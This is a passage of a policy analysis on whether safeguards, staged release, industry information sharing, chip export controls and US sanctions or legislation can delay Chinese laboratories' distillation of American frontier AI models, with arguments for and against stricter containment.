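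That would be a delay of one or two months, and the safeguards caused only part of it. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one anonymous person, and a company that misses a deadline has reason to blame outside obstacles. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three to four times as large. If that is true, Zhipu's capabilities have slipped less than one would infer from the flagship's delay.

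Larger estimates of the lag include other causes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months, but attributes it to export controls and the state of China's own chips as well as the distillation crackdown. The average lag since 2023 was about seven months. Even if the two figures measure the same thing, all these causes together would add only about two months.

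### Distillers who switch providers

According to Anthropic, Fable's cyber safeguards made Zhipu's attempts unproductive, and Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The case is therefore good evidence for guarding a dangerous field closely, but little evidence about detecting fake accounts.

It also suggests that containment for every provider depends on the strongest model that distillers can still extract from, whoever sells it. If the other company's model was nearly as good as Fable at finding software flaws, Zhipu lost very little by switching. Anthropic doesn't name that model or compare the results, so outsiders can't tell how much of Fable's capability stayed contained.

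Moonshot appears to have made a similar move. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot had begun using Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work and that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes. If so, the safeguards gained some time, even though Moonshot found other models to copy. How much more time they gain now depends largely on Google and Meta.

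### New releases and restricted models

MiniMax's move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release shows that a distiller with working accounts can start on a new model almost at once. Any delay has to come from collecting enough answers, training on them and releasing the result. The case doesn't show how long those steps took or how much MiniMax learned from the new model.

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. A campaign should be easier to notice among a small number of known customers, so seeing none is stronger evidence that none took place than it would be for a public model. But distillers may not have tried simply because they could reach Opus and Fable more easily. Even without distilling the Mythos models, a rival could develop similar skills through its own research or extract them from another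 company's public model.

These two cases are a reasonable argument for staged release, in which a provider gives a new model to a small group first and to everyone later. If a distiller needs six months to copy a model once it has access, and the provider waits three months before general release, the copy arrives after nine months, unless a competitor sells an equally capable model in the meantime.

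A restricted model also produces few transcripts that anyone could sell. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers the purchase of conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

Waiting hurts honest customers, including security teams that could have used the model to fix their own software. The provider also loses revenue, and the companies with early access gain an advantage over their competitors.

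Verified access is a narrower restriction. The provider sells the model to everyone but allows sensitive work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity only for users who show who they are and why they need it. Most customers would rarely notice the restriction, but independent researchers and small companies may struggle to prove that their work is legitimate.

The restriction could also contain less capability than it appears to. If training on harmless answers improves dangerous skills as much as Anthropic's research suggests it might, a distiller could get much of what it wanted from the unrestricted fields.

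### Sharing evidence between companies

Suppose a transfer station spreads 3,000 accounts evenly over three providers, and one provider discovers the network addresses behind its 1,000. If it shares the addresses, the other two can use them to look for the remaining 2,000. Sharing also makes it harder for a distiller to move from one provider to the next.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across all these companies and the aggregators.

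Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing information. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report from April that American laboratories shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed. Just Security argues that exchanging narrow security information, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks, would probably be lawful. However, lawyers would still have to analyse each case, which is slow given that operators replace accounts within hours. Just Security proposes a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like the one they issued on cybersecurity information in 2014, followed by a legal safe harbour from Congress.

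Some caution is justified because the companies that would share this information compete with one another and with many of their own customers. A shared blacklist could shut out a start-up lawfully building a rival product, and one company's mistake could cut an honest customer off from every frontier model. The risk would be smaller if companies shared evidence and each decided for itself whether to close an account.

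### Chip export controls

Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. This is partly right. Collecting answers takes few chips, but training a model the size of GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, takes a great many.

Chinese laboratories have worked around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a company that supplies American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs an export licence if the centre gives Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 processors.

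That limit still allows substantial training. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million processor-hours on a similar Nvidia chip, which would take about five months with 750 chips. Fine-tuning an existing model on distilled answers takes much less computing, so the limit restricts training large new models more than it restricts distillation.

The effect on those large models could be considerable. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. That delay is longer than any reported from anti-distillation defences. But Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Zhipu has partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, according to Constantin.

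### Sanctions and legislation

By early December 2026, the US government had issued warnings and offered help to American companies, but apparently had not penalised any company specifically for distillation. In April, the White House promised in a memorandum, NSTM-4, to share information with AI companies, develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The joint advisory followed in September.

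The most readily available penalty is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled goods. In June, officials held off on adding a large group of organisations to the list. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a government panel had approved the additions but the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the government had still not listed any company over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

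In November, the Commerce Department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, to the Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited a risk that the companies would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not say in the rule that a diversion had occurred.

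Zhipu's record raises doubts about how well Entity List designations work against distillation. The US government put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, and the company still ran extraction campaigns against Claude in 2026. But Zhipu was listed for helping to modernise China's military, so it had no reason to expect that ending distillation would get it off the list.

Just Security recommends escalating sanctions in stages, with conditions for reversing each one. The government would start with the Entity List, then use emergency economic powers against proxy operators and the individuals responsible, and finally block all dealings with the laboratories. It argues that account bans do distillers little harm, so only governments can make extraction unattractive. But companies have created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of earlier listings, and China could retaliate by restricting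 exports of critical minerals.

One of two relevant bills that Congress has considered, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to identify and publicly list foreign companies that extract American models. It would also authorise sanctions, which the president could choose not to use. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets China get round chip controls. A committee voted 43 to 0 in favour, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

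The milder AI Cyber Defense Act, announced in October, would direct NIST, a federal standards agency, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. George Whitesides, one of the sponsors, defends the bill by saying that each month in which rivals cannot copy American progress gives more time to build safeguards.

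### Arguments against stricter containment

Measures that delay dangerous copies also delay useful models, because the same weights can have both harmful and beneficial uses. Cheap open models let people work without sending their data to a provider, and let researchers examine the weights directly. Several studies of defences against distillation, including *DistillGuard*, relied on Alibaba's Qwen models. American companies have also built products on Chinese open models, and *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* acknowledges that full sanctions would raise hard legal questions for these companies. Even the milder Entity List measures would require cloud companies to screen more customers.

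The model theft bill could also affect honest researchers. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction relies heavily on violations of providers' terms of service. Companies write those terms themselves, change them often and sometimes use them to forbid harmless activities. Maldonado would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing. Maldonado would also require the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it listed, which matters because much of that evidence would come from the American companies making the accusations.

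Those companies have a commercial interest in raising alarm about distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic pointed to distillation in July when it called for tighter export controls. Such controls would also hold back its competitors. The safety argument may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to ask which models it covers. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous skills as an older Claude model, protecting the older model from distillation mainly protects revenue. The safety case is strongest for new models that are well ahead of every open one.

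A more basic objection is that independent progress will end containment anyway. This is the limit I in the formula for the delay, and its length is disputed. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have made genuine engineering advances, which suggests that the limit may be fairly short. Pat Harrigan, the other sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, believes that countries such as China deliberately stay six to twelve months behind, copying American models for 5 to 10% of the cost and saving their resources for later.

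If Harrigan is right, blocking distillation could also give laboratories that can no longer copy more reason to invest in their own research. The defences might then lengthen the delay for the next few models but shorten it for later ones. This risk is smaller if the laboratories already spend as much on research as they can.

Even a short delay can be valuable if people use it well. Suppose an unguarded copy of a model that is very good at finding software flaws appears six months after the original. In that time, software companies can use the original to find and fix many of the flaws the copy could find, and those fixes still protect users after the copy arrives. Six months would probably help less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine or treatment usually takes longer than fixing a program.
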